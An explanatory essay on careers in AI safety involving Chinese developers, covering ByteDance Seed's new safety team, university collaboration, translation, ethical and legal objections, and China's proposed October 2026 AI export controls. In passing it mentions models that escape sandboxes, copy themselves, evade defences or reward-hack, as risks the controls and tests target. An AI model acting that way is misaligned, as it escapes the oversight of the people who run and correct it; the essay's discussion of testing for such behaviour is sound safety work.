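The advice comes with strong warnings. 80,000 Hours thinks a safety researcher can contribute if the company's leaders already care about the risks, because employees can't easily change their leaders' attitudes from below. Otherwise the new employee might just speed up the technology and worsen the race between developers. Some jobs look good for the world but mostly help the company succeed, and outsiders can't easily tell which teams have real backing. Companies sometimes start to take safety seriously only after a well-known incident, so an employee may have to spend years building trust and then act when one happens.

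Suppose an engineer has two job offers. One is to test unreleased models for biological misuse and report to the head of the model team. The other is to train a coding agent to follow instructions more reliably. Both count as alignment or safety work, and the coding job might prevent some accidents. But the company would pay for that work anyway because it makes a better product, and her skill might bring the next model forward by a few weeks. The testing job adds something the company might otherwise leave out, provided somebody acts on her results.

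Before accepting either offer, she could ask whether the team sees models before launch, whether it has ever delayed one, and whether she would be free to publish. She could also ask what would happen if she found a serious problem two days before a release, since a manager who can't answer has probably never had to consider that question.

On paper, ByteDance's new team does fairly well by these standards. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as well as agent safety, and its head, Yan Lin, reports directly to Wu Yonghui, who runs Seed. It absorbed Seed's existing responsible AI team and some of the staff who worked on chat models. Lianhe Zaobao also reported that the team will work with outside research institutes and testers, and The News International mentions plans for independent validation. None of this shows whether the team can stop a launch. Wu is also responsible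 for building the models, so he will have to choose between safety and the schedule when they conflict.

Chinese citizenship matters less for technical jobs at companies than for work close to the government, according to 80,000 Hours, but jobs in China are difficult without good Chinese. Since October 2025 China has offered a K visa that makes it easier for foreign scientists and engineers to work there. People who don't want to move to China could apply to Seed's offices in the United States or Singapore. In February 2026 Seed advertised nearly 100 American jobs, though most of the listed duties involved improving its models.

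80,000 Hours calls its investigation shallow and expects the median person working on coordination between China and the West to have little impact. The work would have a large effect only if AI's dangers are serious, the coordination problem can be solved but won't be without deliberate effort, and the person has good judgement and holds an important post at the right time. 80,000 Hours still recommends the work to people who are especially suited to it, because the impact could be very large if all these conditions hold.

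### Joint research and translation

Researchers can also work with companies through universities, which takes less commitment. A foreign group and a Chinese group could together develop a safeguard for open-weight models, which a developer could then test on a model too large for either university to run. 80,000 Hours says that academics sometimes collaborate with AI companies on safety. It points early-career researchers to labs that already do safety work, such as Yang Yaodong's at Peking University and Zhang Quanshi's interpretability lab at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Senior academics have more freedom and could start a safety project at any well-funded lab.

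No such project is publicly known to have changed a company's release. University labs may have more effect through their students, if those who learn to test models for deception go on to work at Alibaba or ByteDance, but nobody seems to have measured this.

Translating English work on AI into Chinese is less obviously needed than it used to be. The Chinese editions of *Human Compatible* and *Life 3.0*, two popular books about advanced AI, benefited from advisers who knew the subject. But 80,000 Hours cites Jeffrey Ding's observation that Chinese outlets quickly translate Western AI news, while much less is translated out of Chinese. Another Chinese version of a famous English paper would therefore probably change little.

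Translating Chinese documents into English fills a bigger gap. Ding's translation of CAICT's safety report and the work of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology let foreigners check what Chinese institutions have promised and cite those promises when talking to them. Translation costs little and carries few risks, but full-time jobs doing it are rare.

### Objections to working with Chinese developers

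A company might use safety research as publicity, hiring a few researchers and mentioning them in interviews without changing how it releases its models. Outside researchers can guard against this by asking for a small concession, such as the right to publish bad results or a delayed release if a model fails a safety test. If the company refuses, they should keep their names off the project.

Safety work can also make models more capable. A good method for preventing reward hacking, for example, is worth money to a developer. This is a strong reason not to offer free help with problems that companies already want to solve. It applies much less to incident reporting or tests for biological misuse, which have little commercial value to a developer.

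Complicity in censorship is harder to deal with. The newsletter Lingua Sinica points out that the Party's definitions of safety make up a substantial part of the CAC's tests, and that the CAC sits under the Party's Propaganda Department. TC260's framework also deals with self-copying models and sandbox escapes, so Daniel Remler overstates the case in *Red Lines* when he argues that China's AI governance is "an instrument of political control" and not about safety in the Western sense at all. But the tools for safety and censorship do overlap. A classifier that spots questions about nerve agents could, with different training examples, spot questions about Uyghur detention, and a method that removes knowledge of pathogens from a model might also remove knowledge of a massacre.

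Some work is much harder to repurpose, such as confining agents, protecting weights from theft or testing whether a model copies itself. A researcher could do only that work and refuse to build content filters, although a small start-up might not let her. She still couldn't control what her employer does for the state. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law obliges organisations and citizens to support intelligence work, and companies such as SenseTime have sold surveillance technology to the police. Some people will reasonably decide that this rules out a company job, but they can still publish tests.

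American restrictions affect careers as well as projects. Z.ai, Huawei, SenseTime and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence are all on US trade lists, and 80,000 Hours warns that working for one of them could make it harder to get an American security clearance or join sensitive projects later. Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology has suggested that long stays in China, or close and continuing contact with Chinese nationals, could have the same effect. The rules aren't entirely consistent, since the US government's Boren Awards pay future officials to study in countries including China. Britain vets students from China and some other countries before they can take postgraduate courses in AI. Anyone who might want a government job would be wise to get advice before accepting a post in Beijing, because the damage may be permanent.

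Ordinary scientific contact has also become harder. CoinGeek's *Chinese groups push for neutral global AI governance* reported that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, refused papers from some Chinese scholars in 2026 because of US sanctions and barred them from peer review. It also reported that Chinese scientific societies shunned the conference in response. American export rules generally exempt published research, which is another advantage of publishing tests openly.

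Chinese suspicion of foreign motives limits all of these approaches. In 2021 China sanctioned the Mercator Institute for China Studies, Europe's leading think tank on the country, in retaliation for European sanctions. Foreigners who tell Chinese companies to slow down will sound like competitors, but they may get a better hearing if they bring a test that an American model has already done badly on, especially if a Chinese colleague presents it. The foreign ministry has left some room for such cooperation. Its spokesman Guo Jiakun said in September 2026 that "no single country or enterprise can develop effective solutions on its own", according to ETV Bharat.

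### The October 2026 export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. The deadline for comments is 15 November, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). A temporary duty to register such exports with the commerce ministry began immediately.

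The draft would require a licence to export the core technology of a frontier model, including its weights and source code. A model counts as frontier if it was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's top ten. According to ChinaTalk, no released Chinese model had reached the training threshold by 20 October, but four had passed the parameter threshold, including Kimi K3. The draft would also ban some AI outright. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* lists the банned systems as those with high success rates at running malicious code, evading defences, escaping sandboxes or copying themselves.

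Much outside research could continue. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reported that the controls wouldn't cover open-source technology and research that is already public, and foreigners could still use Chinese models through apps and APIs. Outside researchers could therefore still test models after release, as they do now. The ministry also promised "automatic licensing" for open-source exports. Nobody knows how long this would take, though Colville notes that a similar licence for imported goods usually takes ten working days.

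The rules could do the most harm to testing before release. If Moonshot wanted a foreign institute to examine the weights of an unpublished model, it might need a licence. If the model was good at escaping sandboxes, Moonshot might not be allowed to send the weights at all, even though such models most need outside review. The draft also touches on international research and standards-setting, so joint projects with companies could need legal advice too. Testers could avoid some of these problems by working on the company's own computers in China or by giving their tests to a Chinese partner.

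According to ChinaTalk, the rankings that count under the top-ten rule include rankings of safety performance. A developer that did well in an international safety ranking might therefore have to apply for a licence it would otherwise not need, which gives developers a small reason to avoid being rated.

The ban could still help outside researchers. The ministry says it wants to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, and a company can't know whether the ban covers its model unless it tests for hacking, sandbox escape and self-copying. If the final version keeps the ban, companies will need tests that officials accept, and researchers in China and abroad have already published several that companies could use. A company might rush out its next model before the rules take effect. It might also prefer an easy test, so it matters who decides how hard the tests are.
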